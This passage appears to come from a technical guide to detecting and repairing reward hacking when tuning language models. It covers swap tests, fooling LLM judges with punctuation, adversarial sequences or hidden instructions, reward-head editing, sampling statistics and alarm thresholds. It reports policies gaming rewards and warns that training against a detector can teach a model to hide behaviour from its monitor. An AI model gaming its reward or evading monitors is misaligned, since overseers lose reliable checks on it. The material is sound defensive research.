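They also show that the differences between prompts are not just noise. Six reward models each selected the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, human raters had given the selected answers an average of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average reward, estimated from separate answers, replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33. The constants evidently carry some information about quality, which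 helps with selecting data but interferes with a swap test.

A checker can also move a single suspicious phrase into the reference model's answers. If this raises their reward under many prompts, the score comes from the phrase itself. This test should catch the universal suffix that Yan and colleagues found, which swapping the whole output might miss.

The swap test can't catch exploits that depend on the prompt. A Korean translation of the gymnastics sentence would lose its score when paired with a different source, just as a correct Chinese translation would.

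### How far reward models use the prompt

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of reward models that score maths solutions. The scores hardly changed. Without any selection, a language model solved an average of 64.4% of problems on four benchmarks. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with a reward model raised this to 66.5%, and to 66.1% when the input omitted the question. With only four candidates, removing the question halved the improvement.

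A written solution usually repeats much of the question, which makes this result less alarming. Pairing solutions with other questions changed the scores more than removing the question did, and altering the numbers in the question changed them most, particularly on simple word problems. These reward models do use the question, mostly to check whether the solution is consistent with it. Removing the question leaves nothing for the solution to be inconsistent with, so substituting a wrong question is a better test.

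A harder version of the swap uses an answer to a closely related prompt. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers. In some pairs, one answer was correct and the other answered a similar but different prompt. The reward models preferred the correct answer in 47% to 92% of these pairs, and four of the eight scored 54% or lower, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The pairs come from a deliberately difficult benchmark, so the models would probably do better with unrelated prompts. But a policy could still earn a high reward from the four weakest models by answering an easier question than the one the user asked.

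### Comparing the available judges

Reference answers tie a score to the task only if the scorer uses them properly. Word matching does, but BLEURT rewarded the hotel reviews and the LLM judges in Zhao and colleagues' work rewarded empty replies, even though both had references. Open questions usually have many good answers, so scoring against a single reference would penalise most of them.

Comparing the meaning of the input and output works well for translation, though it is weak at catching copies and short additions. Open-ended tasks have no equivalent check, because an answer shouldn't mean the same as the question. For summaries, a checker can test whether the source supports each statement, but a model can pass this test by saying less, as with the news summaries that left out numbers.

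A language model is the most practical substitute because it can judge almost any task, but its error rate depends on the questions. Punctuation alone fooled GPT-4o in up to 35% of cases on one set of questions, far more often than on the set described earlier. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found short, plausible sequences that flipped the verdicts of several open judges, and the weakness carried over to a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also covers deliberate attacks, such as hiding instructions in an answer or breaking up words with emojis so that the judge misses harmful content. Training can reinforce such tricks if the judge supplies the policy's reward, but is much less likely to do so if the judge only evaluates the policy afterwards.

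Metric interference also occurs when the scorer is a language model. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the average Prometheus 2 rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. They also cite findings that language models are biased towards outputs from their own model family, so the judge should come from a different family than the policy.

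Many of the judges in these studies are old. Newer ones may be harder to fool, but they are not necessarily better at every kind of judgement. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose answers with average ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, about the same as reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

A judge's ratings are more convincing when it has extra information. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a reference translation as well as the source, and assigned the minimum score to wrong-language outputs. Their fully patched reward raised one model's average rating from 57 to 67 out of 100 across more than 1,400 translation directions. Because they didn't use Gemini in training, its ratings are better evidence of improvement than their MetricX scores, which come from the model that supplied the reward.

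People remain the best judges of a translation, but persuasive wrong answers can mislead them, as Wen and colleagues showed.

| Judge | What can fool it | Use on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching with a reference | little, but it penalises good paraphrases | only where the answer is largely fixed |
| Learned metric or second reward model | flaws shared with the reward | yes |
| Similarity to the input | copying, short additions | no equivalent; partial substitute for summaries |
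| Language model | empty openers, planted text, its own family's style | yes |
| People | persuasive errors, especially under time pressure | yes, with time and sources |

### Repairing the reward model

Once a second scorer has exposed a flaw, developers can try to remove it from the reward model. *HARVE* does this without retraining. A scalar reward model turns each answer into a hidden state h and computes the reward as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights called the reward head. The method changes only w:

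1. Collect pairs of good and faulty answers, and keep those where the reward model prefers the faulty one.
2. For each type of fault, average the difference between the two hidden states. This gives a direction associated with the exploit.
3. Reduce the part of w that lies along these directions: w_new = w − αPw, where P projects onto the space they span.

Suppose w is (2, 1) and the exploit direction is (1, 0). With α = 1, the new weights are (0, 1), and the exploit no longer affects the reward. With α = 1.5, they are (−1, 1), so the feature that used to raise the reward now lowers it. The researchers chose α separately for each reward model. All eight values were above 1 (from 1.10 to 2.50), so the edited models penalise these directions, which could also lower the reward for good answers that share the same style.

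Liu, Bo and colleagues report that, after editing, the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the good answer rose by 21.1 percentage points on the targeted faults, although their results for individual models average about 24. Most of the faulty answers, including all those used to find the directions, were good answers rewritten by GPT-5-mini, so part of the improvement could come from recognising its style. But the edit also helped six of the eight models with off-topic answers, which came from another source and were not among the targets, so style is probably not the full explanation.

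The researchers did not tune a policy on an edited reward model. A policy tuned on one might find another flaw, as happened after each of the first two patches in Liu and colleagues' translation experiments. A checker could still use the edit to detect known exploits, though this is also untested. The original score minus the edited score equals αw · Ph, which measures how much an answer gained from the known exploit directions.

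### Do known misses predict exploits?

If tuning exploits a scorer's mistakes, then a list of known mistakes should predict what a tuned model will do. Two cases support this. Zouhar and colleagues documented COMET's weakness on wrong-language output. Two years later, tuning on MetricX, a different metric with a similar weakness, led a model to exploit it. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, human raters slightly preferred longer summaries with more copied text, and tuning greatly increased both length and copying.

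The lists in the assistant's answers were harder to foresee because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. As a detector, COMET-QE missed nearly all detached translations, but when He and colleagues tuned on QE models from the same family, the most common errors were wrong languages and abnormal lengths. They mentioned hallucinations among the high-reward errors but did not count them, so the known weakness may have contributed less to the errors, or its effects may have been harder to see.

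A policy can also leave a reward model's flaw unexploited until developers block an easier way to raise the reward. Reward models' preference for confident answers was well documented, but in Lamparth and colleagues' experiments the policy became more confident only after they penalised length.

Lyu and colleagues' experiments with planted patterns give the most direct test. Exposure, which accounts for both how much the judge overrates a pattern and how often the policy produces it, predicted the winning exploit much better than the overrating alone. Suppose a training step uses 8,000 outputs. A severe flaw that affects one output in a million comes up about once in 125 steps. A milder flaw that affects one output in 100 comes up about 80 times in every step, so it will probably spread first.

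Known misses are therefore good candidates to check, but a checker should rank them by how often the untuned model already produces each kind of output. The list will always be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues used gibberish to get high scores from a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark, and nothing in that ranking indicated the flaw.

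## Checking a training run step by step

A developer who tunes a general model can't run every check on every output, and some checks are most useful before training starts. A sensible order is:

1. Score known faults with the reward.
2. Run the detectors on the reference model and record how often each one flags an output.
3. During training, save a checkpoint (a copy of the policy) at fixed intervals and sample its outputs.
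4. Run cheap checks, such as language, length and duplicates, on every sampled output. Run costly ones, such as a second judge or a human reader, on part of the sample.
5. Read the outputs with the highest rewards.
6. Continue, roll back to an earlier checkpoint, or repair the reward.

These steps come from separate studies, and nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

### Probing the reward before training

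The first step is to take a few hundred prompts with good answers and add faulty answers to each: a padded one, one in the wrong language, a stock reply, and a confident wrong answer. The next is to count how often a faulty answer's reward is at least as high as the good answer's. In the whisky example, scoring two faulty translations beside the correct one was enough to reveal both kinds of error that increased sharply in He and colleagues' runs. A handmade list will miss some faults, so Beigi and colleagues automate the search by running their hacker model against the frozen reward model before the main tuning begins.

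Some flaws matter sooner than others. An earlier section described exposure, which combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found another clue. They tuned Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for any answer with a planted feature: certain words, a blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout. Six of their eight runs ended in exploitation. From the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they computed

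odds ratio = [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where a is the share of good answers that have the feature and b the share of poor answers that have it.

| Training data | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
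| Health questions | certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both datasets, a higher ratio was associated with an earlier start, probably because training reinforces whatever good answers already contain, including a meaningless feature. A checker could estimate the ratio from the reference model's outputs before training, but six runs with one small model are weak evidence for relying on it.

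### How many outputs to sample, and how often

If a fault affects a share p of outputs, a sample of n outputs contains at least one faulty output with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p, which is 300 outputs for a fault rate of 1%, 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%. If a detector catches 80% of faults, it needs about 3,700 outputs for a 95% chance of flagging at least one at a fault rate of 0.1%. If a careful reader finds no faults in 3,000 outputs, the rate is probably below 0.1%.

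The outputs should come from different prompts. Suppose a fault always appears under one prompt in 1,000 and never under the others. Eight samples from each of 375 prompts also make 3,000 outputs, but they have only a 31% chance of including the fault.

Detecting an increase in the fault rate takes more data than finding a single fault. The earlier measure, (a − b)/√(a + b), compares fault counts from two samples of the same size. With 3,000 outputs from each model, a rise from 0.1% to 1% means about 3 faults against 30, and the measure is 4.7, which is convincing. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the measure is only 1, and reaching 3 would take 27,000 outputs from each model.

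Training already produces many outputs that can be checked. He and colleagues generated 8,192 candidate translations in each round, enough to contain about eight instances of a fault with a 0.1% rate. Checks that need little compute can run on all of these. Comparing checkpoints still requires a separate, fixed set of prompts, because the training prompts change from round to round.

How often to sample depends on how fast a fault can spread. In five of the six runs with exploitation, Wang and colleagues saw the planted feature's incidence rise by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start. Suppose the odds of a fault double every 10 steps, starting from a rate of 0.1%. The rate would then reach 1% after about 33 steps and 50% after another 66. Sampling every 10 steps would give six or seven chances to react between those two points, while sampling every 100 steps might give none.

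A low initial rate of exploitation does not justify sampling outputs less often. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which small Qwen models could exploit loopholes in coding tasks. Some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach a 50% exploitation rate. Repeated runs with identical settings also reached that rate at different times. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the median time for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. These loopholes were in programmed rewards, so the simulation method may work less well for learned rewards.

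### What a flag is worth

Take a detector with 80% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%, applied to 3,000 outputs:

| Fault rate | Faulty outputs | Caught | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 6 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 14% |
| 2% | 60 | 48 | 29 | 77 | 62% |
| 20% | 600 | 480 | 24 | 504 | 95% |

At a fault rate of 0.2%, the total is only 5 flags higher than with no faults, which is about as much as it varies by chance. The count therefore gives no early warning, and a single flag is not a reason to stop a run. But reading 35 outputs takes little time, and a reader can notice if five of them share a fault, which the count doesn't show.

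When 2% of outputs are faulty, the number of flags alone clearly shows a problem. At 20%, nearly every flag is correct, so a developer can trust the flags without reading the outputs. But the developer hardly needs a detector to notice the problem, since a random sample of 20 outputs would include a faulty one 99% of the time. The detector is then more useful for measuring the rate at each checkpoint and finding where the rise began.

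Real fault rates can be lower than any in the table. In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) ran a detector on translations by ALMA-7B-R, a model based on Llama-2. The detector flagged between 0.01% of translations (English to German) and 0.46% (English to Chinese). If those were the true fault rates, the detector in the table would be right in 27% of its flags for Chinese and fewer than 1% for German.

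The figures in the table also depend on recall staying at 80%. Tuning may create a fault that is new to the detector, or change the model's style enough to cause more false alarms, so a person should also label some outputs from later checkpoints.

### Choosing thresholds

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms matters more than raising recall. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the recall of the detector in the table from 80% to 50% and its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. At a fault rate of 0.2%, the share of its flags that are correct rises from 14% to 50%.

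Tang and colleagues chose a strict threshold and had native speakers check the flagged translations. They confirmed serious errors in 97% of the flagged translations into Chinese and 87% of those into German. The threshold flagged 47 of about 473,000 German translations, so about six were false alarms, or about 0.001% of all German translations. The strict threshold probably lowered recall, which the check didn't measure.

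A second threshold sets how many flags trigger an alarm. If the detector flags 1% of the reference model's outputs, a sample of 3,000 should contain about 30 flags, with a standard deviation of 5.4. A threshold of 46 flags is about three standard deviations above that. With the detector in the table, the expected count exceeds 46 once about 0.7% of outputs are faulty. Ten detectors and 50 checkpoints make 500 comparisons, so roughly one false alarm is likely over a whole run. Requiring two alarms in a row, on fresh prompts, removes most false alarms but delays detection by one interval.

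Miao and colleagues use their share of outliers in this way, to stop runs early and to choose training settings.

Any single threshold for when exploitation starts is somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues dated the start using two signals: the gap between the full reward and the judge's score without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring outputs with the planted feature. Across 12 pairs of thresholds, the estimated start varied by only 4 steps when the feature was certain words in answers to health questions, but by 142 steps for the layout feature. A gradual change has no exact starting point, so it is better to report a range.

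### Where to spend the reading time

An exploitative output scores well by definition, so the best place to look is the top of the reward ranking. Suppose 30 of 3,000 outputs are faulty and all 30 are among the 300 with the highest rewards. Reading 30 of those 300 at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty output, compared with 26% when reading 30 from the whole sample. The ranking should use each output's reward minus the average reward for its prompt, which removes arbitrary constant differences between prompts.

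Reviewers should read both flagged outputs and a random sample, since the sample may reveal faults that the reward and the detectors both miss. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, sends an output to a human reviewer if any of its automatic methods flags it. It also hides 30% of each task's tests from the agent, up to ten tests, and treats a solution as suspicious if it passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. For a general model, questions with known answers can serve the same purpose as hidden tests if the questions are kept out of training.

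Readers should see early and late outputs side by side. A single answer that praises itself may look normal, and the problem becomes clear only when most answers do it. Wang and colleagues gave several monitors the outputs and total rewards from their six runs with exploitation, but not the separate bonus. An AI agent that compared checkpoints found when exploitation began in all six, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step alone missed three of the six.

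### Separating old faults from new ones

A fault in a tuned model may have existed before tuning. Measuring its rate at every saved checkpoint, with the same prompts and settings, shows whether it has increased. For example, Liu and colleagues' model already produced some output in the wrong language before tuning, and the QE-only run greatly increased it. The few wrong-language outputs that remained after they added a language check may also predate tuning, since the untuned model produced even more of them.

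The number of failures can stay the same while the prompts that fail change. After Tang and colleagues tuned ALMA-7B-R to avoid hallucinations, the detector still flagged 80 translations into Chinese. Fewer than half came from source sentences on which the original model had also failed, and only three were identical to the original model's translations. The failures on other sentences may not be new, because a model may fail on a sentence only some of the time. Sampling the original model 20 times on each of those sentences would show whether it sometimes fails on them too.

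An increase alone doesn't show that the reward caused it. To test this, researchers can start several short runs from the same checkpoint with different reward strengths, plus a control run that picks outputs at random instead of by reward.

| Pattern | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same rate in the reference model and at every checkpoint | the model already had the fault |
| Same increase in the control run | training on the model's own outputs |
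| Larger increase than in the control run, and an earlier one under a stronger reward | reward exploitation |

Because GRPO standardises rewards, strengthening the reward here means reducing the KL penalty or giving the suspicious component more weight. Wang and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. With larger bonuses, the policy found the planted feature sooner, but the feature then spread at about the same speed, so the starting time is more useful to compare than the speed. Each setting needs at least two or three runs because Deng and colleagues' identical runs differed so much.

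### Continue, roll back or repair

If a fault is rare and its rate is steady, training can continue. If the rate is rising, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint may be enough when the aim is only to release a good model. He and colleagues show training curves for one QE model in four settings. In two of them, translation quality rose before it fell, so an earlier checkpoint was a reasonable choice. In another, quality fell from the start, which left no good checkpoint to return to.

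Rolling back and then resuming with the same reward mostly just delays the fault. In the doubling example, a fault rate of 0.1% at the checkpoint grows to 50% in only about 100 steps. The developer should therefore repair the reward and probe it again before training further, because the patches in the translation experiments opened new loopholes.

The most obvious fix is to make the detector that found the fault part of the reward. This can work well, as the language checks showed, but it trains the policy to satisfy the detector, so a low flag rate is no longer independent evidence. Deng and colleagues warn that such training can teach the model to hide the behaviour from the monitor. Liu and colleagues used the same language identifier in the reward and in the evaluation, so the improvement in language consistency needs independent support, which their spBLEU scores and human ratings partly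 provide.

### Hallucination-focused preference tuning

Tang and colleagues used a detector to choose the training data. They translated between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages with ALMA-7B-R and flagged translations with BLASER-QE. For each flagged translation, they sampled 40 alternatives from the model and picked the one that LaBSE rated closest to the source. They kept the pair if the alternative passed BLASER-QE. This gave 16,612 pairs of a good and a bad translation of the same sentence x, and training minimised

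loss = −log σ(β · log [P(good | x) / P(bad | x)]) − log P(good | x)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first term favours the good translation over the bad one, and the second is ordinary likelihood training on the good one. In the full method, the first term also took account of how far apart the two translations' detector scores were.

On new text, the average share of flagged translations fell from 0.127% to 0.005%, a 96% reduction. For French, Italian and Spanish, which the tuning data didn't include, it fell by 89%. The average COMET score dropped by one point, and adding pairs chosen for general quality recovered most of that loss.

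The same detector selected the pairs and measured the result, so the result may overstate the improvement. As an independent check, Tang and colleagues applied the repeated n-gram rule. The share of translations it flagged fell by 92%, from 0.81% to 0.06%, which is good evidence that repetition became rarer. But the rule doesn't detect fluent text that is detached from the source, and between 14% and 42% of the original flagged translations, depending on the language, were not repetitive. The remaining 0.06% is also more than ten times the rate measured with BLASER-QE. Human ratings of the tuned model's translations would show how many faults both detectors miss.

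A looser threshold for selecting pairs produced more training examples but also more than three times as many flagged translations after tuning.

Removing the likelihood term had a much worse effect. For English to Russian, flagged translations rose from 186 to 83,836 out of about 473,000, although they became rarer in the other four languages. The first term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the good translation's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and the bad one's from 0.01 to 0.00001, the ratio rises from 1 to 100 while both become less likely. The lost probability must go to other outputs, which may be worse than either. This probably explains the collapse in Russian. Because only one language got worse, a developer should record fault rates separately for each language or task.

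### A detector in the training of a general model

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes on Gemma-3-12B's hidden states to reduce the model's unsupported factual claims. One set of probes flagged doubtful claims. The policy then had to maintain, retract or correct each one, and a second set of probes rewarded good retractions and corrections. Computing these rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search.

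The full system made 58% fewer unsupported claims. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the policy writing fewer such claims on its own. The rest came from corrections during writing and their effect on the text that followed. The policy's unassisted answers contained about as many checkable claims as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become vaguer.

The probes in the reward ranked corrections about as well after training as before, so a detector can remain useful after some optimisation against it. It helped that during training the probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model, which the policy could influence only through its text. Prasad and colleagues warn that more optimisation could change the result. Gemini labelled the probes' training data and measured the final error rate, so its mistakes could affect both. The researchers also audited examples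 by hand.

### Keeping one check out of training

At least one check should be used neither in the reward nor to select training data. Ideally it should not be used to choose checkpoints or settings either, because repeated choices favour whatever the check overrates. Liu and colleagues used spBLEU to choose the weight of their word alignment score, so their human ratings are better evidence than their spBLEU results. If the reward includes a language identifier, the outside check can be a script check. If the reward includes a judge, the outside check can be a judge from another model family.

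Even a check that training never used can become less accurate, because tuning changes the model. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tuned Gemma-3-1B on pairs of answers chosen either by a text classifier or by probes. They then tested other probes that they had kept out of training:

| Chooser of the training pairs | Toxic outputs | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of probes retrained afterwards |
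|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Initially, 23% of outputs were toxic. Surprisingly, tuning on the text classifier damaged the held-out probes more than tuning on probes did. But each condition had only one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% could easily be due to chance. The text classifier also measured toxicity in all three conditions, which may favour the model tuned on it.

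The held-out check should be tested again after tuning, on newly labelled outputs from the final model. Otherwise, a low flag rate could mean either that the fault has become rare or that the detector no longer catches it.
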